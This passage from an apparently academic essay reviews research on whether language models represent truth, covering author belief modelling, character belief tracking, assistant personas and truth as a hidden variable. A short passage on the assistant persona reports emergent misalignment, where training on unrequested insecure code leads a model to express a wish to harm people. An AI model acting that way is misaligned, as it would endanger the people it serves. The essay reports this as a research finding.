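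Friend supports this with experiments. Deena Weisberg and Joshua Goodstein gave people three stories, from realistic to very unrealistic, and asked whether various facts the stories never mentioned were true in each story. For the realistic story, participants accepted about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts. For the other two, they accepted mathematical facts at the same rate but only about half of the scientific ones. In another study, people read chapters of a novel in which time runs backwards, stands still or goes in a circle. Those without literary training did no better than chance at judging inferences that depended on how time worked. Readers evidently start by assuming that a story's world is like the actual one, and find it hard to reason about worlds that are very different.

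A network of limited size also has reason to store shared background once and record only how each story differs from it. Suppose 1,000 novels share a background of 10,000 facts and each novel changes 20 of them. Storing a full background for every novel takes 10 million entries, while storing it once with a list of each novel's changes takes 30,000. Storing a fact once and treating a hundred reports as copies of it saves space in the same way.

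On this objection, a predictor still needs many narrated worlds, because it has to keep track of the 20,000 changes, but those worlds depend on a common base. That can be tested. Researchers have edited GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They could give the edited model the opening of a romance in which two people agree to meet at the tower. If the characters take a train to Rome, fiction and fact draw on the same stored entry. If they still go to Paris, the network stores at least some of its fictional geography separately.

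### Whose default?

A defender of the narrated-worlds view can accept that these worlds share a common base but deny that the base is the actual world. Authors leave out what they expect readers to fill in, and readers can fill in only what they believe. On this reply, which is in effect Lewis's second analysis, the base is the set of beliefs that authors assume their readers hold. Those beliefs are mostly accurate because people are mostly right about queens and rivers.

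Friend considers the reply and rejects it. In one of Walton's examples, a storyteller in a society that believes the Earth is flat ends a tale with a ship sailing beyond the horizon. The original audience would conclude that the ship fell off, which favours the reply. But shared beliefs leave large gaps. A reader of Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall* who wants to know about a Tudor event that the characters mention should look up what happened, not what the public believes happened. And if a society's beliefs alone settled what is true in its stories, slavery would be just in every story from a society that thought it was. The chapter *Fictional truth* also defends the first analysis against the standard counterexamples.

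These objections are good ones if the question is what readers ought to imagine, but a text predictor has to anticipate what someone wrote. Badura and Berto point out that the first analysis makes it true in the Holmes stories that Donald Trump wins the 2016 election. No sentence by Conan Doyle could depend on that. Mantel's sentences do depend on Tudor events that most of her readers have never heard of, but only on those that she knew about or that left traces in her sources. The reply therefore looks stronger for prediction than it does in the philosophy of fiction.

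To separate the two defaults, an experimenter needs a story whose outcome depends on a fact that its original readers had wrong and that the text never states. Cholera would be a suitable subject, because most doctors in 1850 blamed it on foul air, but it actually spreads through contaminated water. The story could follow two sisters in London during an epidemic. One lives on a clean, airy street and drinks from a pump beside a cesspool, and the other lives above a stinking ditch and drinks only beer. The experimenter gives a base model the same text twice, labeled once as a magazine story from 1850 and once as a novel from 2015, and compares the probabilities it assigns to each sister falling ill.

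If the default is the actual world, the sister who uses the pump should be the likelier victim in both versions. If the default is what readers are assumed to believe, the sister above the ditch should be the likelier victim only in the 1850 version. Defenders of the actual-world default could say that the date is a feature of the work that excludes modern medicine. But if a date alone can exclude whatever people at the time did not believe, the two defaults lead to nearly the same predictions.

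Even a clear result for belief would not show whose belief it was, because the writer of an 1850 magazine story probably agreed with its readers about foul air. Badura and Berto describe a case where they disagree. Kurt, an opponent of the regime in Nazi Germany, writes a novel with a Jewish hero and a Nazi antagonist. On Lewis's second analysis, the community's belief that the hero is a lesser human being carries over into the novel. Kurt would never have continued the novel on that basis, and a predictor that had inferred his convictions from the earlier chapters would predict the next one better than a predictor that relied only on what most Germans of the time believed.

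## The view that a predictor models the beliefs of many authors

Kurt's convictions help to predict his next chapter even though few of his neighbours share them. If the same is true of every text in the corpus, a predictor improves its predictions by inferring what each writer believes and wants. Andreas set out this view in a 2022 paper, which uses product reviews as an example of a corpus that contradicts itself.

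### From a belief to a sentence

Andreas starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's belief-desire-intention model of action. In this model, a person has beliefs about which of many possible states the world is in and desires about which states should follow, and these lead to an intention to act. When the intention is to tell somebody something, the resulting action is an utterance. For example, a woman who believes that the last ferry leaves at nine and wants her brother to catch it writes to him, "Be at the pier by half past eight."

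If B stands for beliefs, D for desires, I for an intention and U for the utterance, the probability of a text is

P(U) = Σ P(B, D) × P(I | B, D) × P(U | I)

The sum runs over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions that a writer might have. This is the mixture formula with states of mind in place of sources. The network is trained only on U, with no data on the writers' states of mind.

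Andreas claims that networks trained this way sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of what the writer and other people in the text believe, desire and intend as they predict the text. Andreas also claims that these representations then affect the network's output much as a person's state of mind affects what the person says.

In his example, a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the next word is "sentient", the writer holds a rare and presumably false belief, and a plausible continuation depends on what else such a person believes. Neither facts about rutabagas nor the most common statements about them help much.

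His evidence from real networks includes the unit that tracked sentiment in Amazon reviews. Its value predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review's star rating was good or bad, and setting the value directly made the network write praise or complaints. He also cites a test of language models on questions that people online usually get wrong. The models answered about 38 per cent truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20 per cent after a prompt full of conspiracy theories.

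The inference often fails. GPT-3 wrote one passage that no writer with coherent beliefs would produce, in which the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then says she always made it for them.

### The incoherent encyclopedia

To show how a network could learn about authors without labels, Andreas invented an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A third of the authors are A-type and believe every statement on one list, which includes "cats are mammals". Another third are B-type and believe every statement on a different list. The rest are O-type and believe both lists, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and consists of ten statements that the author believes. Articles are not labeled with the author's type.

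Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older kind of network that processes one token at a time and keeps a running summary called its hidden state.

Suppose the two lists are equally long and share no statements. One statement from list A rules out a B-type author. The author is then A-type with probability 2/3, because an O-type author draws from list A only half the time. After five statements, all from list A, the probability is 32/33. One statement from each list shows that the author is O-type.

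The network learned to make this inference. Of the articles it generated, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 per cent with a B-type author and the other 36 per cent only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type in new articles with 98 per cent accuracy, which is about as good as possible. If each token is one statement, one in 16 O-type articles has drawn from only one list by then, which limits accuracy to 97.9 per cent.

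Andreas then started the network from the average hidden state for A-type articles. It produced A-type text 89 per cent of the time and O-type text otherwise, so the representation of the author also controlled the output.

Real authors write for a purpose instead of reciting random lists, and their beliefs are too complicated to list. Most importantly, the example leaves out any fact about which authors are right. Swapping the names A and B would leave the corpus statistically unchanged, so nothing the network learned from it could mark one list as true. For truth to matter, the authors who are right would need to share some other feature that shows in their writing, as they do in the view that truth emerges as a hidden variable.

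### Does the network itself believe anything?

Andreas concludes that the network as a whole has no beliefs about its toy world, since the articles it was trained on contradict each other. He likewise sees no reason to expect a real language model as a whole to believe or disbelieve any proposition if the people who wrote its corpus have incompatible beliefs. In his view, only the individuals that the model imitates in a given context have beliefs.

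The forum post *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a language model to an improv actor who changes character as the scene changes. Its author says the model has "a bunch of fragments" and suggests that it has no clear boundary between fantasy and reality when asked for the kinetic energy of a bludger, a ball in the Harry Potter books. A commenter replied that the chatbot in the post's screenshot had said it was talking about the Harry Potter universe.

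Andreas's conclusion is most convincing where authors disagree. Authors hardly ever disagree about whether dropped cups fall, so a network could store one answer for all of them. One could reasonably call that answer a belief of the whole network. The encyclopedia experiment provides no evidence against this, because it includes no statements that every author accepts.

### One sentence, three writers

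This view and the narrated-worlds view lead to different predictions about writers who present the same state of affairs. Suppose a text contains the sentence "The dam is sound and the valley is safe."

| Writer | What the writer believes | Likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer who misread the survey | The dam is sound | Prints the measurements and invites others to check them |
| An owner who has seen the cracks | The dam is failing | Cites unnamed experts and attacks the critics |
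| A novelist | There is no such dam | A night watchman hears water where there should be none |

The engineer and the owner both describe a world in which the dam holds. A predictor that represented only that world would predict the same continuation for both. To do better, it has to represent the owner's real belief and the wish to conceal it. For predicting the novel, the novelist's beliefs about dams matter less than the plan for the plot.

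A defender of narrated worlds could include the writer in each candidate world, so that one world has a sound dam and an honest engineer, and another has a cracked dam and a lying owner. The two views then predict the same text. They differ only on how a network stores the information, in particular whether it keeps what someone believes separate from how things are.

### Tracking what a character believes

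Experiments on this view mostly use characters in very short stories. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) could correctly complete both "Anna thinks the cup is" and "In fact the cup is", although base models needed a few worked examples first.

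To find out how, the researchers copied small parts of a model's internal state from one text into another. Replacing the part that holds the colour with its equivalent from a text about a different colour changed the model's answer, almost equally well whether the question was about Anna's belief or about reality. The model therefore stores the colour in a general-purpose place, which the researchers call a slot.

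Another part, at the end of the question, selects whose colour to report. When the researchers copied it from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, the model always switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and never gave the colour from the other text. Removing this selector from OLMo-2 reduced its accuracy on Anna's belief from 96 per cent to zero. A separate selector handles questions about the cup's real colour.

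This is good causal evidence for Andreas's second claim, at least for characters. But "reality" in these texts is only what the narrator says, so the experiment separates a character's belief from the narrated world, not from the actual one. The text also labels the belief, whereas the predictor gets no label showing that the owner of the dam is lying. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same arrangement handles counterfactual, fictional and past situations, which suggests that these networks may represent a belief as just one kind of narrated world.

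Beliefs that a model has to infer are harder. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used the false-belief task, a standard test in child psychology. In a typical story, somebody moves a book, and Dave either sees this or doesn't. The model then completes a sentence about where Dave thinks the book is or where he looks for it.

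The researchers tested base models at many points in their training. Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance at every size. When Dave had missed the move, only the two larger OLMo 2 models beat chance, and they did so only late in training and only if the sentence said "thinks". With "looks for", they did worse than chance, mostly predicting that Dave would look where the book actually was. Post-training helped the larger of the two with these sentences.

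The successes were partly due to the word "thinks", which made the old location more likely even when Dave had watched the move. The largest model made a similar mistake about the person who had moved the book. This may be because people tend to write "thinks" when a belief is doubtful. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compared 41 models with people and found that people share this bias, and that its strength in people falls within the range seen across the models. But people were more sensitive than the models to what the character had seen.

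Larger models can follow a more systematic procedure. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 processes stories in which one character fills a container with beer and another fills a second container with coffee. The model tags the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. When asked what the second character believes the second container holds, the model finds the tag for "second drink" and then looks back to retrieve the word "coffee".

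The researchers checked this with another story, where the correct answer was the first drink, tea. They copied the state of the final token from that story into the original one. When they copied it from the middle layers, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the correct answer to either question. When they copied it from later layers, the model answered "tea". The state therefore holds a pointer to the answer in the middle layers and the answer itself in the later ones.

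This belief tracking is not robust. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which probes could read a character's belief separately from what an all-knowing reader would believe, but irrelevant changes to the prompt disturbed the model's representation of the character's belief much more than that of the reader's. A 2023 test used conversations in which someone leaves and misses some news. When *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran it, newer models did much better than those of 2023 but still worse than people.

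### When the user is the one who is wrong

Chatbots often fail at a seemingly simpler task, reporting a belief that the user has just stated. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 13,000 questions. If a user writes "I believe that" followed by some claim, and then asks whether they believe it, the correct answer is yes whether or not the claim is true. GPT-4o answered correctly for 98.2 per cent of true claims and 64.4 per cent of false ones.

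The published version covers 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released in or after May 2024 were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that", the difference was only 1.6 per cent.

A model that can report Mary's false belief evidently has some way to represent false beliefs. But when the user holds the false belief, the chatbot corrects it instead of reporting it. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who led the research, gives the example of telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10 per cent of their brains. When he asks what fraction he believes they use, ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth.

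Zou takes this to mean that models lack a complete and consistent picture of the user. Suzgun and colleagues also suggested that the cause may be the data used in instruction training, a part of post-training. That explanation better fits the difference between Mary and the user, since developers train assistants to correct users' misconceptions and have little reason to train them to correct Mary's.

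The tested models are also old by now. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* lists GPT-4o and DeepSeek among them. A better test of Andreas's claims would use a base model. The test could give the model a letter whose writer believes the 10 per cent myth, then have it predict what the writer says about a course that promises to unlock the rest of the brain.

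### The assistant as a default speaker

If a base model has no beliefs of its own, post-training can be understood as giving it a default speaker whose beliefs it then expresses. Marks and colleagues credit Andreas among others for this idea. They treat each training example as evidence about the assistant's character, so the model in effect asks what sort of person would give this reply to this prompt. (The asking is a figure of speech for a change in probabilities.)

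This view explains some strange results. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. The bird names are evidence that the speaker lives in the nineteenth century, and the speaker's other beliefs change to match. Training a model to write insecure code that nobody asked for can make the model express a wish to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. If the prompts ask for insecure code, the same code is not evidence of malice, and the broader change does not occur.

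Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default speaker in three post-trained models. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a bard and a ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. These averages differed mainly in how closely they resembled the ordinary assistant's activations, which lay near one extreme, close to those for consultants and reviewers.

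The researchers then took this direction from two post-trained models and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. When given "My job is to" to complete, the base models more often described the work of therapists and consultants, and less often a religious purpose. The assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters that the base model had already learned, with the idea of being an AI added mainly in post-training.

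The assistant is only the character a model plays by default. When told to act as an economist, Qwen, a Chinese model, still said that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers moved its activations away from the assistant, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Conversations about users' emotional troubles or the model's own nature moved the activations in the same direction without any intervention.

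"Selection" may also make post-training sound more orderly than it is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the ordinary assistant as a random mix of personas inherited from the corpus. To replace the mix with one designed character, its researchers inserted short reflections by the character into documents during the first stage of training, so that post-training would only have to attach the assistant to that character.

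*Story Imprinting* (2026) presents a more serious difficulty. After further training on third-person stories about human characters, models showed some of the characters' traits when responding as the assistant, including arbitrary ones such as mentioning bees after an unrelated trigger. The stories did not mention the assistant, and the corpus is unlikely to have contained a ready-made persona with that habit.

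### Whose beliefs lie behind a role

A default speaker can have stable beliefs even if the network as a whole has none. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's outputs fit a single set of beliefs, and reports that such beliefs predicted models' choices in one-off decision problems. The results concern only prediction, so they do not settle whether the beliefs belong to the network or to the character it plays.

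Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this by having post-trained models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They used probes on the models' activations to measure how true various falsehoods looked, including ones the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

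After training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, but its score for the falsehoods the character believed rose by only 0.05. When challenged, it defended them 14 per cent of the time. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more thorough method of shaping an assistant's apparent values and beliefs, which includes training the model on its own descriptions of itself in character. With this method, the score rose by 0.12 and the model defended the falsehoods 62 per cent of the time. Emergent misalignment raised the score for a different set of falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, by 0.28.

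If inferring a new speaker replaced one set of beliefs with another, playing Darwin should have changed the probe's output much more. The small change could mean that the network stores facts that stay the same whoever is speaking, which would count against Andreas's conclusion. Or the speaker may still be the assistant, pretending to be Darwin. *Many Are My Names* (2026) supports the second explanation. It identifies internal features that, when researchers strengthen them, make the assistant reappear mid-role and comment on how to play the role.

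Testing base models could separate the two explanations, since they have no trained assistant character that could be pretending to be Darwin. An experimenter could give a base model a long series of Darwin's actual letters and apply the same probe to statements about the aether. If the scores still barely changed, that would greatly strengthen the case that the model uses one store of facts for all speakers.

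## The view that truth emerges as a hidden variable separating reliable from unreliable writers

The two lists in Andreas's encyclopedia were interchangeable, so nothing in the corpus could mark one of them as true. Real writers' errors, however, tend to go together across subjects. Someone who is wrong about the Moon landing is more likely than most people to be wrong about vaccines. On the hidden-variable view, a network that predicts enough text learns this pattern and comes to represent one general property of a writer, roughly "gets things right", which affects its predictions on every subject. In the earlier arithmetic, where a single falsehood lowered the probability of a reliable writer from 0.80 to 0.22, the predictor represented this property from the start. On this view, networks learn to represent it from unlabelled text.

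### The persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues proposed this idea in 2023 to explain how other researchers had been able to read the truth of a statement from a model's activations. If a model simply produced whatever appears most often in its corpus, there would be no reason for its activations to distinguish truths from popular falsehoods.

Joshi and colleagues add a level to Andreas's account of authors by grouping individual sources, which they call agents, into personas. The BBC and the New York Times agree about many things and write in a similar formal style, so a model can learn to treat them alike. The grouping matters because no source is right about everything. If a medical journal covers vaccines but not bridges, and an engineering handbook covers bridges but not vaccines, a model could only learn a notion of truth that applies to both subjects by linking the two sources. Joshi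 and colleagues define truthful text as text that fits what most experts in a field agree on, and untruthful text as plausible falsehoods that occur in the corpus, as opposed to ones that a model makes up.

According to the hypothesis, a model infers from the context whether a truthful persona is writing and continues the text accordingly, which it can do only if truthful writers have features in common.

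### The evidence from Alpaca

To test the first claim, Joshi and colleagues used Alpaca, a model post-trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They recorded Alpaca's activations while it processed each question, let it answer, and had a second model judge whether the answer was truthful. They then trained linear probes to predict that verdict from the activations alone. The best probe reached about 65 per cent on the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Probes on activations from the standard instruction before the question did no better than chance, and scores rose as the model processed more of the question. The researchers conclude that the model infers what kind of writer would be answering before it answers.

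The probe may simply have detected whether Alpaca knew the answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes on trivia questions to predict whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer correctly. The probes failed on mathematical word problems but still worked on questions such as which country Hungerford is in. Hardly anyone spreads falsehoods about where Hungerford is, so an unreliable persona is an unlikely explanation. Replies of "I don't know" also tended to have low probe scores, which suggests that the probes detected the model's confidence. TruthfulQA is different because most of its wrong answers are popular beliefs, but a score of 65 per cent is compatible with either explanation.

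Joshi and colleagues' second experiment is harder to explain by confidence. They trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80 per cent of the questions and tested it on the other 20 per cent. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality teaches a model nothing about whether one day's weather reflects the climate. Yet the share of truthful answers to the unseen questions rose from 39 to 74 per cent after this training, and fell from 39 to 10 per cent when the model was trained on false answers instead.

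| Further training | Truthful answers, judged by a model (%) | Truthful answers, judged by people (%) | Second set of misconceptions, judged by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| Another ordinary question set (MS MARCO) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The last two rows show that practice at answering questions did not help. Training on a fifth of the questions also worked as well as training on four fifths, which is easier to explain if the training activated something the model already had.

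Training on true answers may not have made Alpaca more truthful in general. As the researchers point out, many of the questions rest on a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca could have improved partly by learning to contradict the question. The second set of misconceptions, from a different benchmark, supports this suspicion, since the gain there was only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10. Training on false answers did carry over to that set, with a drop of more than 20 points.

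### Two camps in an artificial arithmetic

The second claim concerns the corpus, so Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on data that they controlled. Each example named an agent and gave an equation with an invented operator. Every operator had two possible meanings. Applied to 3 and 2, for example, it might give 5 under one meaning and 1 under the other. The researchers randomly chose which meaning counted as true. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80 per cent of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20 per cent of the time.

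In one version of the data, two agents were truthful about every operator and two about none. In the other, each agent was truthful about different operators, so the agents who gave true answers had nothing else in common. The researchers trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the network would answer truthfully, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better in the first version, and their scores varied more from run to run in the second.

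In a related experiment, the researchers left one of four operators out of the training data for some agents. When the data contained a truthful and an untruthful group, the network extended each agent's record to the missing operator, so it gave true answers for an agent who had been truthful on the other three. Without such groups, it gave false answers for the most truthful agent, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about that operator.

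The network apparently computed both answers and then selected one. Just before it answered, a probe could recover the true answer from its activations with at least 92 per cent accuracy and the false answer with at least 79 per cent, whichever kind of agent was speaking. Control probes for unrelated answers stayed below 50 per cent. If large models work the same way, training on a few true answers could change which answer they select without teaching them new ones. This would fit the Alpaca result.

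The experiment shows that a network needs shared features to generalise from one subject to another, but not that it can identify which statements are true. The untruthful agents shared a false rule for each operator, just as the truthful agents shared a true one, and the researchers chose at random which rule counted as true. The network learned to distinguish the two groups, but someone who knew the labels had to say which group was truthful.

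### What a bit of truth is worth

Joshi and colleagues left open which features truthful writers share in real text. If the main shared feature is formal style, a model will mistake well-edited propaganda for the truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed style from the problem. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. For example, a text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than other texts to go on to say that the Earth is flat.

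Their data reduces this to sequences of four tokens, x y x′ y′. Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise, the program that generates the data draws both at random from the full set of attributes, A. A hidden bit T is 1 (true) in the first case and 0 (false) in the second, and is not included among the tokens.

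The network predicts y′ after seeing x and y. T must be 0 if y is wrong and is almost certainly 1 if y is right, because a random draw from the |A| attributes is correct with probability only 1/|A|. The value of inferring T is the amount by which it reduces the lowest possible loss on y′.

A predictor that uses T has zero loss on true sequences, where y′ is bound to be g(x′). On false sequences all attributes are equally likely, so its loss is log₂|A|. On average,

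L(with T) = (1 − ρ) log₂|A|

For a predictor that ignores T, the correct attribute has probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|, and each wrong one has probability (1 − ρ)/|A|. When |A| is large, its average loss comes to

L(without T) ≈ −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂|A|

The last term is the same in both, so inferring T saves

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is the uncertainty in T itself. It is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, about 0.47 bits at 0.9 and about 0.08 bits at 0.99.

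The last figure is small, but with 512 attributes it nearly halves the loss on y′, from 0.17 to 0.09 bits. Most of the saving comes from the 1 per cent of sequences that are false, where a predictor that ignored T would still assign 99 per cent probability to an answer that rarely appears.

### How a mismatch becomes visible

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a very small network can compute T. Its single layer averages contributions from the tokens so far. During training, each subject comes to add its correct attribute and subtract itself, and each attribute comes to add the subject it belongs to and subtract itself.

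For example, the phrase "the capital of France" adds "Paris" to the activation vector and subtracts "the capital of France". If "Paris" comes next, it adds "the capital of France" and subtracts "Paris", so everything cancels. If "Rome" comes next, it adds "the capital of Italy" and subtracts "Rome", so all four contributions remain. The vector is therefore shorter after a true pair than after a false one.

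A linear probe cannot detect that difference before the network's next step, since the leftovers point in a different direction for every false pair. In that step, this network, like other language models, normalises its activations by dividing the vector by its length. A component that is present in either case, such as a marker for the token's position, then makes up a larger share of the vector when the rest has cancelled. In the simplest case, with all weights equal to 1, the marker has a value of 1/√2, or 0.71, after a true pair and 1/√3, or 0.58, after a false pair. A single threshold between those values separates true from false pairs for every subject. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear separator exists at that position in this network without normalisation.

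The same step adjusts the network's confidence. After a true pair, the scaling makes the correct answer for the second subject stand out more. After the false pair "the capital of France" and "Rome", the uncancelled "Paris" scores as high as "British" when the network predicts Churchill's nationality, so the prediction becomes less certain.

### Facts first, then truth

In a version of the network with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, where training could adjust every parameter, learning had two phases. The network memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of examples, and at that stage it predicted them with almost complete certainty even in false sequences. The linear separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the network's confidence on false sequences fell at about the same time. This order makes sense, because the network can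 detect a mismatch only once it has stored the correct attribute.

The separation also appeared when only one sequence in a thousand was false, though it took longer. When all sequences were true, it appeared only in the simplest network, where the researchers had fixed the attention in place. It didn't appear in the other networks because attending to the first pair no longer helped with the second. Transformers with up to nine layers went through the same two phases on English sentences about simple facts, although each was trained on only one kind of fact, such as where people work.

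In a real language model the phases overlap. Ravfogel and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B at different points in its training, using groups of factual statements in which those before the last were either all true or all false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly (%) | Probe score for true versus false context (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 54.7 | 0.67 |
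| 80,000 | 82.2 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.83 |

The probe improved while the model was still memorising, perhaps because a real corpus keeps supplying new facts. In Pythia, the separation built up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no sign that normalisation produced it. They present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could form, and the experiment is best understood as evidence of that possibility. It shows that training a model to predict can create such a direction without labels or stylistic cues, but how large models arrive at theirs is still unknown.

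### What false sentences do to a real model

If a model infers how reliable a text is, it should be less likely to give true answers after false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer's probability was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. In the earlier example with reliable and unreliable writers, an ideal predictor's estimate would fall about threefold, so a drop of this size is not a malfunction. The researchers then shifted the model's activations in the direction from the average for false sentences to the average for true ones. This tended to raise the correct answer's probability, even after false sentences, so the direction influences the model's predictions.

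However, all the sentences were about languages, so there may be a simpler explanation. A model may continue a pattern of wrong languages without representing truth, and any language mentioned in the false sentences becomes more likely to come up again. *Pigeonholing* (2026) shows how strong copying can be. It gave seven models hard multiple-choice questions after showing them wrong answers. More than 75 per cent of the models' own wrong choices repeated a mistake from the context, even though the researchers had picked those mistakes at random. The models also became more confident after seeing answers, including incorrect ones. Ravfogel and colleagues' theory predicts less confidence after a falsehood, but their false sentences were about other people and did not suggest an answer to the question being asked.

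Early errors also make later errors more likely in longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted mistakes into a model's record of its own earlier steps and found that the more mistakes there were, the less accurate later steps became. Larger models were no less affected. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some models still did badly on an arithmetic puzzle after correctly judging the draft they were shown to be wrong, while others partly recovered. Neither result shows whether the models were copying errors or inferring that the writer was unreliable, since a model that has recognised one error has good reason to predict more from the same writer.

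A cleaner test would put false sentences about rivers or chemical elements before a question about languages, so that the model could not copy a wrong answer from them. If the probability of the correct language still fell, and fell more than it did after true sentences on the same subject, the model would have to be tracking something like reliability.

### Do falsehoods keep company in real text?

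The hypothesis also depends on falsehoods clustering in the corpus. Ravfogel and colleagues support this with a collection of documents in which annotators had labelled each event, 2.09 per cent of them as "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, both events would be certain-false in 0.044 per cent of pairs from the same document. The actual figure was 0.09 per cent, about twice as high.

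But the label means that an event did not happen according to the document, not that the document asserted something false. In *MAVEN-FACT*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) told annotators to judge from the text alone whether an event happened. In one of their examples, a driver braked but was "unable to stop" in time. The stop is labelled certain-false because the text reports that it did not occur, and that report may be accurate. The documents are also the introductions of Wikipedia articles, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) in *MAVEN*, which supplied the texts, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles.

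The statements that cluster, then, are true statements about events that did not happen. For example, an article on a cancelled concert tour will mention several concerts that never took place. The annotation rules also add some clustering, because if an event did not happen, annotators were to give its preconditions in the same document the same label. The figures are therefore not evidence that false claims occur together.

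Psychology offers better evidence. According to *Still very much dead and alive* (Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky, 2026), one of the most reliable findings about conspiracy theories is that people who believe one are more likely to believe others, including unrelated and made-up ones. This holds for theories that can't both be true, such as that Princess Diana was murdered and that she faked her own death. In data from 8,590 people, the strongest believers had a 91 per cent chance of giving incompatible theories probabilities that add up to more than 1.

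Critics had objected that the correlation between belief in incompatible theories comes mostly from people who reject both, and that fewer than 3 per cent accept both. The objection matters for the psychology of contradiction but much less for a text predictor, because if the same people reject both theories, true statements still occur together.

These are survey answers, whereas a predictor learns only from what people write. *Interconnectedness and (in)coherence as a signature of conspiracy worldviews* (2022) compared conspiracy texts with other texts about the same events. The conspiracy texts covered more varied topics, but were also more interconnected and more similar to each other. The hypothesis requires this pattern, at least for this kind of falsehood. Ordinary mistakes probably cluster much less, since a historian who gets the date of a battle wrong is still a reliable source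 on who won it.

Fiction fits the hypothesis badly because a single bit for "true" or "false" is too crude to describe it. In the toy data, one false attribute means that the next is random, but the invented railway in the Victorian detective story left most predictions about London unchanged.

### If unreliable writers agree

As Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, "true" in their data means "frequent". The two always coincide because the errors are random. Even if only a tenth of the sequences were true, a subject's correct attribute would follow it about 10 per cent of the time, while each of the 511 wrong attributes would follow it less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

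Suppose instead that the unreliable writers all repeat the same false attributes, f(x). Using the hidden bit reduces the loss by exactly as much as before, since a predictor that uses it has no loss on y′ for either group, and one that ignores it has a loss of H₂(ρ). But the bit now indicates only which group is writing. At ρ = 0.5, exchanging f and g would leave the corpus statistically unchanged. At ρ = 0.4, the false attributes are more common than the true ones. Cancellation also no longer helps, because true and false answers would cancel to the same degree in a network that had stored both sets equally well.

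In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) gave small networks mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The largest favoured the correct solution when the errors were random, but in the main experiments none did when the errors followed a single consistent rule.

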